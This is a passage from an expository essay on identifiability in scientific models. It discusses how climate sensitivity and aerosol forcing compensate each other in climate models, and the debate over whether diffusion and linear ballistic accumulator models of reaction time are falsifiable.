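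A model can pass this check and still be useless with the data available. With no prior immunity and constant behaviour, a complete death curve would fix the fatality ratio, but the first 15 days of UK deaths did not. Simulating data of the expected length and quality can reveal this problem in advance. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (2022), Gallo, Frasca and colleagues also tested how uncertain inputs affect quantities that nobody observes. In a model with symptomatic and asymptomatic infections, they shifted the unknown inputs by 30 per cent in the direction that was hardest to detect from the data. In one version, the curves for observed cases and recoveries barely moved, while the hidden number of asymptomatic infections changed a great deal. In another version, the inputs were just as uncertain, but the hidden infections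 were still predictable.

They also proved that measuring one more quantity, or learning one input from outside the model, never makes practical identifiability worse and generally improves it. Which measurement helps most depends on the model. The Oxford model's runs with different at-risk shares had already shown which measurement was missing three months before REACT-2 sent out its first tests.

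## Global warming: climate sensitivity and the unknown cooling by aerosols

Burning coal and oil releases carbon dioxide, which warms the Earth, and small particles called aerosols, most of which cool it. Thermometers record only the net effect, and no single survey can separate the warming from the cooling. The warming since the nineteenth century could therefore mean that the climate responds weakly to greenhouse gases and aerosols have hidden little of the response, or that it responds strongly and aerosols have hidden a lot of it.

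### Forcing and sensitivity

The Earth's temperature stays steady when the planet gives off as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun. A forcing is an outside change that upsets this balance, such as a rise in carbon dioxide, which makes it harder for heat to escape to space. Scientists measure forcing in watts per square metre (W/m²), averaged over the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 4 W/m².

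The planet then warms, and since a warmer planet radiates more heat, the balance gradually returns. Leaving out natural fluctuations, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, write this as

N = F + λΔT

N is the energy imbalance, F the forcing, ΔT the warming so far, and λ the change in the imbalance for each degree of warming. λ is negative in any stable climate, as *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) points out. If F is 4 W/m² and λ is −1.33 W/m² per °C, the imbalance starts at 4 W/m² and falls to zero after about 3 °C of warming. The equilibrium climate sensitivity is this final warming when the forcing comes from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

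The deep ocean takes centuries to warm, so climate scientists also use a shorter-term measure, the transient climate response. This is the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1 per cent a year, has doubled, which takes about 70 years. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 °C for current climate models.

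If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Hansen and Kharecha, 2025) gives the total warming in °C as 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the combined strength of all such feedbacks. Water vapour and ice alone bring g to about 0.5 and the warming to 2.4 °C. Clouds also contribute to g, and a small difference in their contribution changes the warming a lot. If clouds add 0.1, the warming is 3 °C, and if they add 0.25, it is 4.8 °C.

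In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put the sensitivity at 3 °C, give or take 1.5. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, also gives 3 °C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) says the likely range has not narrowed significantly since Charney's report.

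Aerosols cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Cloud droplets also form around them, which makes clouds brighter and can make them last longer. The effect on clouds is larger and much harder to measure. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the forcing from the main long-lived greenhouse gases since 1750 at 3.58 W/m², with a range of 3.27 to 3.91. It estimates the aerosol forcing at −0.96 W/m², with a range of −1.58 to −0.40. The aerosol effect is about a quarter as large, but its range is nearly twice as wide.

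### How the two unknowns cancel

In a simplified version of the problem, greenhouse gases have produced a forcing of 3.5 W/m² and the world has warmed by 1.2 °C. The warming equals the net forcing (greenhouse forcing minus aerosol cooling) multiplied by the climate's response, in degrees per W/m², so each value of aerosol cooling requires a particular response. The last column shows the warming if aerosols later disappear and the greenhouse forcing reaches 5 W/m².

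| Aerosol cooling (W/m²) | Net forcing so far (W/m²) | Response (°C per W/m²) | Warming so far (°C) | Later warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.34 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

Assuming 0.5 W/m² of aerosol cooling instead of none adds 0.3 °C to the predicted later warming, while raising the assumed cooling from 1.0 to 1.5 W/m² adds 0.6 °C. Uncertainty about aerosols therefore extends the range of possible climate sensitivity further upward than downward.

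The rows give different forecasts only if aerosols change relative to greenhouse gases. If both forcings double, greenhouse forcing becomes 7. In the row with aerosol cooling of 0.5, the cooling becomes 1.0 and the warming is 0.4 × (7 − 1), or 2.4 °C. In the row with cooling of 1.5, it becomes 3.0 and the warming is 0.6 × (7 − 3), also 2.4 °C. The climate scientist Reto Knutti noted in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (2008) that this makes projections for the next few decades insensitive to the size of the aerosol forcing, as long as its ratio to greenhouse forcing stays similar.

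A rough calculation with real figures gives a similarly wide range. Forster and colleagues put total human forcing at 3.10 W/m² (range 2.35 to 3.83), human-caused warming at 1.37 °C, and the recent energy imbalance at about 1.12 W/m². The equation above then gives λ = −(3.10 − 1.12)/1.37 = −1.45, and an equilibrium sensitivity of 4/1.45, or 2.8 °C. The lowest forcing in the range gives 4.5 °C and the highest gives 2.0 °C. Schwartz (2012) similarly calculated the shorter-term response from six published estimates of twentieth-century forcing and got 0.23 to 0.51 °C per W/m², with larger forcings giving smaller responses.

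### Why the models matched the record

Climate models divide the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculate how air, water and heat move between them. A model's climate sensitivity results from the whole calculation and is not set directly. But clouds are smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them using approximate formulas with adjustable numbers.

*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) compared models that simulated the warming of the twentieth century. Their total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two, and the models with more forcing had lower climate sensitivity. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose forcing varied by a factor of three.

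Knutti looked for the same pattern in the newer models behind the IPCC's 2007 report and found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing, which he thought was unlikely to be due to chance. To see how much it mattered, he ran a simpler model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol forcings, then selected sets of runs with different correlations. A correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread in simulated warming by about 20 per cent compared with no correlation. A correlation of −0.8 narrowed it by more than half for the twentieth century but had little effect by 2100, when aerosols matter less.

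Modellers may have tuned their models to match the record, but Knutti wrote that it is impossible to know what decisions each group made. Sensitivity is hard to adjust directly because it depends on many interacting processes. But modellers do choose their cloud formulas, their estimates of past forcing and whether to include uncertain effects, and Knutti found it plausible that agreement with observations influenced these choices. Hansen and Kharecha write more bluntly that comparisons among models for the IPCC's reports, which they call "beauty contests", tend to force choices that give realistic warming over the past century.

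One of those choices was whether to include the effect of aerosols on clouds. Only 7 of the 23 models included the brightening of clouds, and only 5 included the change in how long clouds last. In Knutti's simpler model, reducing the total forcing by 0.5 W/m² spoiled the match with observations, and reducing it by 1 W/m² halved the simulated warming. To restore the match after the 0.5 W/m² reduction, the average sensitivity would have had to rise from 3.2 to at least 5.2 °C. Knutti considered it most likely that the aerosol effect was smaller than most aerosol models suggested. Otherwise, the agreement between the models and observations would be "partly spurious".

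Stephen Schwartz and colleagues had argued in 2007 that the good match between simulated and observed warming gave a false sense of certainty. Knutti replied that scientists should treat the warming record as a constraint on the models' inputs and no longer as an independent test of the models. The models are then a sample of the input combinations that fit the past, and their forecasts show what those combinations imply. This is a good answer, but if the record helped to set the inputs, a close match between simulated and observed temperatures is weak evidence that the models have the right sensitivity. Knutti accepted this, and added that a model that reproduces only the century's global temperature need not be correct.

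The compensation between climate sensitivity and forcing was never complete. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, found that a highly sensitive Japanese model warmed the least over the twentieth century and an American model of low to moderate sensitivity warmed the most, largely because their forcings differed. They concluded that giving more weight to models that reproduce the past century well cannot narrow the forecasts.

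Smith and Forster (2021), in *Suppressed Late-20th Century Warming in CMIP6 Models Explained by Forcing*, compared the next two generations of models. In both, the more sensitive models tended to have weaker greenhouse forcing and stronger aerosol cooling, although only the relationship with greenhouse forcing was statistically significant. Part of the relationship may come from the method, since they calculated each model's forcing from its warming and its feedbacks. The older generation matched the temperature record well. The newer models were more sensitive on average but warmed less than the real world from 1960 to 2000, so their makers had evidently not adjusted everything to match the record.

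In this newer generation, clouds are one source of the compensation. Wang, Soden and colleagues (2021) found in *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* that in models where clouds amplify warming more, clouds also tend to respond more strongly to aerosols. Knutti had suggested this possibility, since both effects depend on the same formulas for clouds and rain. If that is the cause, the compensation can arise even if nobody is trying to match the temperature record.

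### Satellite measurements of the energy imbalance

Since 2001, the CERES instruments on NASA satellites have measured how much sunlight the Earth reflects and how much heat it gives off. The imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy has grown since then. This is a different kind of evidence from the surface temperature, but it also has a compensation problem. A model with high sensitivity warms quickly, so it gives off more heat, but it also loses more snow, ice and cloud, so it absorbs more sunlight. These two changes largely offset each other, and Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found no clear relationship between a model's sensitivity and its trend in the total imbalance.

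They did find a link with sensitivity when they looked at sunlight and heat separately. Every model with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C showed only weak trends in both, while the satellites recorded strong ones. In their statistical comparison, all models with a sensitivity of 2.93 °C or less fell outside the satellite range. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), a summary from the Norwegian institute that led the study, says the comparison covered 37 models. The comparison did little to rule out high sensitivity, because trends varied widely among models at 4 °C and above.

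A fall in aerosols could still reconcile a low sensitivity with the satellite measurements, because cleaner air reflects less sunlight, which also increases the amount that the Earth absorbs. In the models this adds about 0.16 W/m² a decade, close to the estimate from observations. Myhre and colleagues calculate that the true effect would have to be at least 50 per cent larger for models with a sensitivity of 2.5 °C to match the satellites, and they consider this unlikely. They also checked whether the models' sea temperatures caused the mismatch, since the eastern Pacific has warmed less than it does in most models. When a low-sensitivity Norwegian model used the observed sea temperatures instead, its trends remained well below the satellite figures.

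Myhre and colleagues compared one run per model with the annual measurements and found that the measured imbalance in 2023 exceeded that in every run. Bimpiri and colleagues used 239 runs of 30 models. Repeated runs of the same model differ because the simulated weather differs, so a set of runs shows how much natural variation can change the result. In this larger set, every annual measurement, including the record of 1.8 W/m² in 2023, fell within the models' range. Most models' trends were still too small. Ten of the 30 had trends consistent with the observed one, and one of the closest was close only because its imbalance jumped where the historical simulation joined the scenario for later years.

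They then compared the average imbalance with sensitivity. For a given forcing, a more sensitive climate sheds less extra heat per degree of warming, so more of the imbalance remains. The models followed this pattern closely, and those with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C, which Bimpiri and colleagues call moderate, best matched the measured average for 2001 to 2025. This estimate depends on the models having similar forcing. If a sensitive climate also had stronger aerosol cooling, its imbalance would be smaller, and a sensitivity above 5 °C might fit the measurements.

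Both studies count against sensitivities well below 3 °C, so they agree more than their titles suggest, but they interpret the trend differently. Myhre and colleagues take it as evidence against low sensitivity. Bimpiri and colleagues note that the models' imbalance was too large early in the period and too small later. They think this points to natural variation, or to forcing that modellers applied incorrectly, more than to sensitivities that are too low. The Pacific was in an unusually cool phase in the early 2000s, which would have reduced the imbalance. Bimpiri and colleagues say they cannot clearly separate these explanations and that more years of data should help.

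The satellites do not measure the size of the imbalance independently. Their raw readings are off by several W/m², so scientists shift them to match the heat that floats and ships measured accumulating in the ocean between 2005 and 2015. The ocean takes up about 90 per cent of the excess energy. The trend is a better check, because the shift doesn't change it. From 2001 to 2025, the imbalance grew by 0.44 W/m² a decade in the satellite data and 0.30 in the ocean data, and the margins of error overlap.

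### Ocean heat, the two hemispheres and the ice age

Combining surface temperatures with ocean heat gives lower estimates. Skeie (2026), in *Observational-based estimates of climate sensitivity*, reports best estimates of 1.9 to 2.2 °C from successive versions of the calculation, which already draws on prior knowledge of the forcing. When she let the aerosol forcing vary more freely, the upper end of the range rose, as expected from the table above. She also tested the method on four climate models whose sensitivity she knew. Most runs gave a figure that was too low, and for one model the answer varied by 4.1 °C from run to run, whereas the real climate provides only one run.

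Gyuleva and colleagues tried to remove this natural variation from the observed trends. Earlier estimates from surface temperature had put the upper limit of the transient response below 2.4 °C. After the correction, and with data up to 2024, surface temperatures and the satellite record together gave 1.9 to 2.6 °C. This result holds only if natural variation caused part of the mismatch between observed and simulated patterns of sea temperature.

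Strong aerosol cooling should also have held back warming more in the Northern Hemisphere than in the Southern, because most industry is in the north and the particles fall out of the air within days or weeks. Wang and colleagues found that the observed difference between the hemispheres over the twentieth century fits models with weak aerosol effects and low sensitivity better than those with strong effects and high sensitivity.

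Hansen and Kharecha reach the opposite conclusion, partly from past climates. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, larger ice sheets and lower greenhouse gas levels, which are recorded in Antarctic ice bubbles, produced a forcing of about −6 W/m² relative to preindustrial times. A reconstruction from the 1970s and 1980s had put the cooling at about 3.6 °C, which implies a sensitivity of 4 × 3.6/6, or 2.4 °C. Newer chemical evidence indicates a cooling of about 7 °C, and Hansen and Kharecha calculate a sensitivity of 4.8 ± 1.2 °C. This calculation is a valuable independent constraint because it doesn't depend on modern aerosols, but it assumes that the forcing estimate is right and that feedbacks in a colder world resemble those in a warming one.

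Hansen and Kharecha then work out how much aerosol cooling the high sensitivity requires. The warming since 1970 fits a sensitivity of about 3 °C if aerosol forcing stayed constant between 1970 and 2005, as the IPCC estimates. If aerosol cooling grew by 0.5 W/m² over those years, the same warming requires a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C, and if it grew by 1 W/m², nearly 6 °C. They argue that aerosol cooling grew because emissions spread from heavily polluted regions to cleaner ones, where extra particles affect clouds more.

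Hansen and Kharecha's other evidence is that the Earth has become darker. It now absorbs nearly 2 W/m² more sunlight than it did 25 years ago, and they attribute 1 to 1.5 W/m² of this to clouds responding to warming. But clouds also change when aerosols decline, so here too a larger aerosol effect can compensate for a smaller response to warming. They suggest that cleaner ship fuel alone may have added up to 0.5 W/m², while Forster and colleagues estimate about 0.1. The larger figure leaves less of the darkening for high sensitivity to explain, and Hansen and Kharecha's lower limit of 1 W/m² reflects this.

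Their final estimate is 4.5 ± 1 °C, and they say they can exclude 3 °C with more than 99 per cent confidence. This exclusion is hard to accept because measurements of the hemispheres and the ocean point to lower values, and Bimpiri and colleagues' range begins at 3 °C. The evidence against a sensitivity below 2.5 °C seems stronger than the evidence for one above 4 °C.

### Predictions that hold for every plausible value

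Greenhouse gases warm the surface under all of the disputed values. Their forcing is positive throughout its range, and so is total human forcing after subtracting the cooling by aerosols. Since λ is negative, a positive forcing warms the planet, and the unknown inputs affect only how much. The minimum in the table for a forcing of 5 W/m² is 1.7 °C of warming, which assumes that aerosols have hidden none of the past warming. Any cooling they did cause would raise that figure, because it would mean that the climate is more sensitive.

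Adding carbon dioxide to the air should warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, because carbon dioxide at that height gives off heat to space. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated this effect in 1967, and weather balloons and satellites have since recorded the cooling. The prediction does not depend on how clouds respond to warming or on how much sunlight aerosols reflect near the ground. A brighter Sun would have warmed both the stratosphere and the surface, so the cooling counts against the Sun as the explanation for the surface warming. Ozone loss has also cooled the stratosphere, so the cooling alone cannot show how much carbon dioxide contributed.

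Some surface patterns depend just as little on the inputs. Crook and Forster list 20 models with transient responses from 1.22 to 2.64 °C, and in every one the Arctic warms more than the tropics when carbon dioxide rises. Other causes of warming could also produce this pattern, so it is more useful for testing the models than for identifying the cause.

Studies that attribute warming to human activity deliberately leave the strength of the response to each forcing free and test whether any strength can match the pattern of warming across the globe and over time. Knutti reports that changes in the Sun and volcanic eruptions cannot match it, even if we assume a stronger response to them, but that human and natural forcings together can. We can therefore test whether humans have warmed the climate without knowing the sensitivity. Several decades of global cooling while greenhouse gases rose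 and aerosols declined would contradict the theory at every plausible sensitivity.

Aerosols are now declining, which makes the compensation easier to detect. Forster and colleagues report that sulphur dioxide emissions from international shipping fell from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020, when stricter fuel rules began. They estimate that lower sulphur emissions from all sources added about 0.1 W/m² to the net forcing between 2020 and 2025. The more warming aerosols had hidden, the faster temperatures should rise as the air clears. But it is uncertain how much aerosol cooling has already gone, so a few years of faster warming will not determine the climate sensitivity.

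## Reaction times: models that fit anything once a technical assumption is dropped

Unlike climate scientists, who have only one warming record, psychologists can repeat an experiment with one thing changed. In one common experiment, a cloud of dots drifts across a screen and a volunteer presses a button to show whether it is moving left or right. The computer records the answer and how long the volunteer took on each of hundreds or thousands of trials.

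Reaction-time results are hard to interpret because people can trade speed for accuracy. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two men, aged 22 and 73, deciding whether strings of letters are words. The younger man is much quicker and the older one makes slightly fewer mistakes. The younger man may be better at the task, or the older one may be more cautious or slower to press the button. Nobody can observe ability or caution directly, so psychologists infer them using models of how a decision builds up. In 2014 Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov proved that the two leading models could match any results if modellers dropped their usual assumptions about one input.

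### The diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator

Roger Ratcliff introduced the diffusion model in 1978. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts between two thresholds, one for each answer. The total drifts towards the correct threshold at an average rate, with random noise from moment to moment, and the person gives the answer whose threshold it reaches first. The simplest version has four inputs: the rate, which reflects how easy the task is for that person; the distance between the thresholds, which reflects caution; the starting point, which reflects bias towards one answer; and the non-decision time, which covers seeing the stimulus and pressing the button.

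If the total starts midway between the thresholds, then

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−va/s²))

average decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(va/2s²)

where v is the rate, a the distance between the thresholds and s the size of the noise. Researchers usually set s to 0.1. With 0.3 seconds of non-decision time, the model gives these results:

| | Rate, v | Distance, a | Correct answers | Average time (seconds) |
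|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.10 | 88% | 0.49 |
| More cautious person | 0.2 | 0.15 | 95% | 0.64 |
| Easier task | 0.3 | 0.10 | 95% | 0.45 |

Here, greater caution and an easier task raise accuracy equally, but caution slows the answers and ease speeds them up. A longer non-decision time would also slow the answers. Accuracy and average time are two numbers, which cannot determine three inputs, so researchers look at the whole distribution of times.

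Heathcote and Matzke (2022) point out that the basic model wrongly predicts the same distribution of times for errors and correct answers. Real errors are sometimes slower than correct answers and sometimes faster. Ratcliff explained slow errors by letting the rate vary from trial to trial. Suppose the rate is 0.3 on half the trials and 0.1 on the rest, with the thresholds 0.10 apart. The person gets 5 per cent of the high-rate trials wrong and 27 per cent of the low-rate trials, so most errors come from the low-rate trials, which take longer. Errors then take 0.22 seconds on average and correct answers 0.19, before adding non-decision time. Letting the starting point vary produces fast errors, because a total that starts near the wrong threshold may reach it quickly.

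The model needs a distribution for each input that varies. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* lists the usual choices: a bell curve (normal distribution) for the rate and a flat distribution for the starting point and the non-decision time. This "full" diffusion model has seven inputs.

The linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) is simpler. In *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, Brown and Heathcote (2008) gave each answer its own running total, which rises in a straight line without noise. The first total to reach its threshold determines the answer. All the variation between trials comes from the starting points and from the rates, which follow bell curves. They called the model's success surprising because older models with independent totals or noiseless growth had described errors poorly.

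### How free rates can match any data

The argument is easiest to follow for the LBA. Suppose a total starts at zero and must reach 100 units. The time it takes is 100 divided by its rate, so at 200 units a second it arrives after 0.5 seconds. Dividing 100 by any decision time likewise gives the rate that would have produced it. The first three columns of the table below show this calculation for four trials. The last column is for a different model, in which the rate never changes.

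| Answer | Decision time (seconds) | Rate of the winning total, if the threshold is always 100 | Threshold, if the rate is always 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.25 | 400 | 50 |
| Right | 0.40 | 250 | 80 |
| Left | 0.50 | 200 | 100 |
| Left | 0.80 | 125 | 160 |

The losing total gets a rate of zero. If the model picks one of these four rows at random on each simulated trial, it answers "left" three times in four and reproduces the observed times for each answer. The same method would work for a person's real data, which would give a longer list or a smooth curve. The distribution of rates re-encodes the data, just as the digits of the long parameter encoded a drawing.

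In the table, each trial's two rates depend on each other, since one is zero whenever the other is not. The LBA normally draws them independently, but it can still match the data. For each moment, one can find the share of trials still undecided in which the person answers "left" just then. That share becomes the left total's chance of arriving at that moment if it has not arrived already, whatever the right total is doing. The "right" answers set the right total's chance in the same way. The race between the two totals then produces the observed answers and times.

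The diffusion model has a single running total, so "left" and "right" answers need rates of the right size in opposite directions. Noise makes the result vary, but the modeller can make its effect as small as they like. The units of evidence are arbitrary, so multiplying the rates and the distances to the thresholds by 100 has the same effect as dividing the noise by 100. If each threshold is 5 units from the start and the rate is 20, the total arrives after 0.25 seconds, and noise of 0.1 changes this by only about 0.0025 seconds, so the model behaves almost exactly like one with no noise.

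An experiment usually has several conditions, such as easy and hard trials. Psychologists expect difficulty to change the rates, so a modeller can match every condition by choosing a new distribution of rates for each level of difficulty. Requiring that difficulty change only the rates therefore rules nothing out. Requiring that the rates stay the same when people are told to hurry is restrictive, because one set of rates then has to account for both the hurried and the careful answers, and this may be impossible. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, considered this second requirement theoretically questionable. For example, someone told to be accurate might also try harder, and so change the rates.

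They concluded that the models' predictive content comes from assumptions "traditionally regarded as implementation details", above all the bell curve. Suppose the rates in the LBA follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, and every total starts at zero. About two-thirds of the rates lie between 150 and 250, giving times from 0.67 down to 0.40 seconds, and about 95 per cent lie between 100 and 300, giving times from 1.0 down to 0.33. The times therefore bunch at the fast end and trail off at the slow end, as human reaction times usually do. If half of someone's answers took about 0.4 seconds and the other half about 0.8, with none in between, no single bell curve of rates could match them, but free rates clustered around 250 and 125 would match them easily. A good fit from the free-rate version would therefore fail Roberts and Pashler's test.

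The last column of the table shows that the variation could come from the thresholds instead. In this approach, called the Grice framework, evidence grows in the same way on every trial with a given stimulus, and the threshold, which represents the person's caution, varies at random. Dzhafarov had already proved in *Grice-Representability of Response Time Distribution Families* that a model of this kind can reproduce any set of reaction times when only one response is possible. If the distributions are unrestricted, we cannot tell from reaction times alone whether the evidence or the threshold varies between trials. Jones and Dzhafarov translated the ordinary diffusion and LBA models, including their bell curves, into the Grice framework to compare them. They found that the two models necessarily predict only a few simple properties of the data.

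### The replies

Two groups replied later in 2014. In *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), Andrew Heathcote, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Scott Brown, two of whom had created the LBA, argued that the proof was correct but unsurprising, because a model with arbitrarily flexible distributions would fit anything. They said this was why nobody had proposed such a model in more than half a century. They also rejected the conclusion that the existing models owe their success to assumptions about distributions.

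The published models could have failed. In 2002 Ratcliff invented several plausible-looking data sets and showed that the standard diffusion model could not fit them. But this tests the whole model, including its bell-curve assumption, while Jones and Dzhafarov asked how much of the model's success depends on each part.

Philip Smith, Ratcliff and Gail McKoon replied that the proof did not apply to the diffusion model as they understood it, because the versions that could fit anything had almost no noise within a trial. In the standard model, this noise causes most of the variation in times. In the starting case of the first table, it alone gives decision times a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds around an average of 0.19. With that noise and that distance between the thresholds, no distribution of rates could make every answer take almost exactly 0.19 seconds. They also said that variation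 from trial to trial, in the starting point as well as the rate, has the limited role of determining whether errors are faster or slower than correct answers, and that both theory and evidence constrain this variation.

Jones and Dzhafarov replied to Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown that researchers cannot tell what has explained the data unless they know which assumptions a prediction depends on. They replied to Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon that nobody had specified a minimum amount of noise for the diffusion model or defended the bell curve as a claim about the mind.

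Both sides accepted the mathematics and agreed that the models can fail under their usual assumptions, but they disagreed about what a good fit is evidence for. If a model fits only because it assumes a bell curve of rates, the data support the bell curve and the accumulation of evidence jointly, and someone who chose the bell curve for convenience has no separate reason to believe in it. The proof doesn't make the accumulation process unnecessary, though, because reaction times can't be predicted from a bell curve of rates without some process that converts rates into times.

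In *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints* (2021), Jones later tested how much flexibility remains under the restrictions critics had asked for. The distribution of rates had to have a single peak and stay the same when people were told to hurry, and the noise had to be as strong as in the original diffusion model. He asked whether the data could still show that starting points vary between trials, which modellers had considered essential for fitting the data. For the LBA, he proved that variation in the rates could produce exactly the same results with a fixed starting point. For the diffusion model, simulations based on real data showed that variation in the rates could closely mimic the effects of varying starting points. The restricted models cannot match everything, but the data still cannot establish whether starting points vary. Some modellers now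 avoid the problem by using races between noisy totals with no variation between trials, so noise within the trial has to account for the whole spread.

### Testing the inputs one at a time

Experimenters know what they changed between conditions, which independently constrains how the inputs should differ. If the model measures what it is supposed to, clearer motion should raise the rate, instructions to be careful should move the thresholds apart, and making one answer more common should shift the starting point. Psychologists call it selective influence when a change affects only the input that theory says it should.

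In an early test by Voss, Rothermund and Voss, people judged whether squares contained more green or orange. Easier squares raised the estimated rate, as expected. Instructions to be careful widened the thresholds, but they also lengthened the estimated non-decision time. According to Dutilh and colleagues, these instructions affected the thresholds, the rate and the non-decision time in a later test of recognition memory by Arnold, Bröder and Bayen.

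At least six studies have found that instructions to hurry can lower the estimated rate, and Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, consider this the most challenging of these failures. Requiring less evidence before answering should not make the evidence worse. The finding is also a problem for the defence of the models, because the assumption that hurrying does not change the rates was the only selective influence assumption that Jones and Dzhafarov found to restrict them.

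### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

Researchers who know what an experiment changed can, even unintentionally, choose an analysis that finds that change. Dutilh and colleagues therefore hid this information from the analysts. Twenty students at the University of Basel judged the direction of moving dots in 18 blocks of 156 trials. Ten per cent of the dots moved together on hard trials, and 20 per cent on easy trials. In some blocks the students saw "too slow" if they took more than 0.8 seconds, and in others they saw "error" after a mistake. In about half the blocks, one direction was twice as common as the other.

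The instructions had a large effect. On hard trials, students averaged 0.52 seconds with 75 per cent correct when told to hurry, and 0.75 seconds with 86 per cent correct when told to be accurate.

Dutilh and colleagues assembled 14 data sets from these trials, each comparing two conditions. Seventeen teams of experts each chose their own method, and no two chose the same one. For each data set, the teams had to say whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time differed between the conditions, and in which direction, so each team gave 56 answers. The experimenters had never tried to change non-decision time, so they marked any reported difference in it as wrong.

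On average, the teams got 71 per cent right. A team that answered "no difference" every time would have scored 52 per cent. Grasman, who used a quick approximate method for the simple diffusion model, had the highest score, 84 per cent. The full diffusion model did no better than the simple one, and two teams that used only rules of thumb, based on long experience with such models, did about as well as the teams that used either model.

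Teams using the same model often made the same mistakes. When only caution differed, many diffusion teams also reported a difference in non-decision time, while LBA teams tended to report one in ease. All the teams had the same data, so the choice of model determined whether the hurried students seemed to press the button faster or to find the dots harder to see.

One of these findings might be correct, because telling people to hurry might really change more than their caution. Dutilh and colleagues therefore marked the answers again on two other assumptions:

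| What the instructions are assumed to change | Simple diffusion | Full diffusion | LBA | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 74% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Caution and ease | 78% | 77% | 76% | 84% |
| Caution and non-decision time | 83% | 78% | 56% | 66% |

The second row leaves out three data sets in which ease and caution changed in opposite directions. The LBA does about as well as the diffusion model if the instructions affect ease, and much worse if they affect non-decision time. The ranking therefore depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with these data. Other evidence supports both alternatives. Rae and colleagues found signs that people told to be accurate also take in evidence faster, and Rinkenauer and colleagues found in brain recordings that people given this instruction may take longer to make the movement.

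The marking scheme had another problem with bias. In three data sets, the experimenters made one direction more common in the same condition in which they told students to be accurate, and most teams missed the intended difference in bias. The teams missed it because the students showed no detectable bias towards the more common direction when they were trying to be accurate.

If inferences about non-decision time are not scored, one team that used a diffusion model gets 93 per cent of the rest right. Dutilh and colleagues warn that they thought of this analysis after seeing the results. But the teams were usually right about whether a task had become easier or people had become more cautious, which are the differences most studies set out to measure.

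### What later studies found

Smith and Lilburn attributed the mistakes about non-decision time to the moving dots. The usual models assume that evidence arrives at full strength from the start. This is reasonable for a spot of light, which the eye registers in about a tenth of a second, but in earlier vision experiments people's judgements of moving dots kept improving for about 450 milliseconds as they watched. If evidence builds up gradually over that time, a model with an abrupt start can fit the delay only if something else changes, such as non-decision time.

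When Smith and Lilburn reanalysed the same data with a rate and noise that grow gradually, the model fitted better overall and its estimates made more sense. Unlike the original teams, Smith and Lilburn were not blind to the manipulations, and they knew which mistakes needed explaining. The vision experiments still support their assumption independently, because they did not use the Basel data to measure how long people take to combine motion signals.

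Other researchers look for changes for which the two models predict different results. *The Tweedledum and Tweedledee of dynamic decisions* explains that both predict faster and more accurate answers when the evidence is stronger. Making the two options easier to tell apart is a better test, because a model that keeps a separate total for each answer need not predict any effect on speed or accuracy.

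*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* concludes that a manipulation rarely affects only one input, but that particular manipulations are strongly associated with particular inputs. Wider thresholds in one group are therefore some reason to call that group more cautious, and a stronger reason if the groups have the same rates and non-decision times.

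In simulations with known inputs, *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models* found that estimates of the rates and thresholds in both models became less accurate with fewer trials or fewer wrong answers. A task that people almost always get right therefore reveals less about how they decide. In the full diffusion model, the variation in the rate from trial to trial is harder to estimate than the average rate, even when the modeller assumes the correct bell curve.

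## Choices under risk: measuring how much a theory rules out

Jones and Dzhafarov identified the assumptions that a reaction-time model needs in order to rule anything out. Economists have gone further and measured how much a theory rules out, and their main test case is how people value lotteries.

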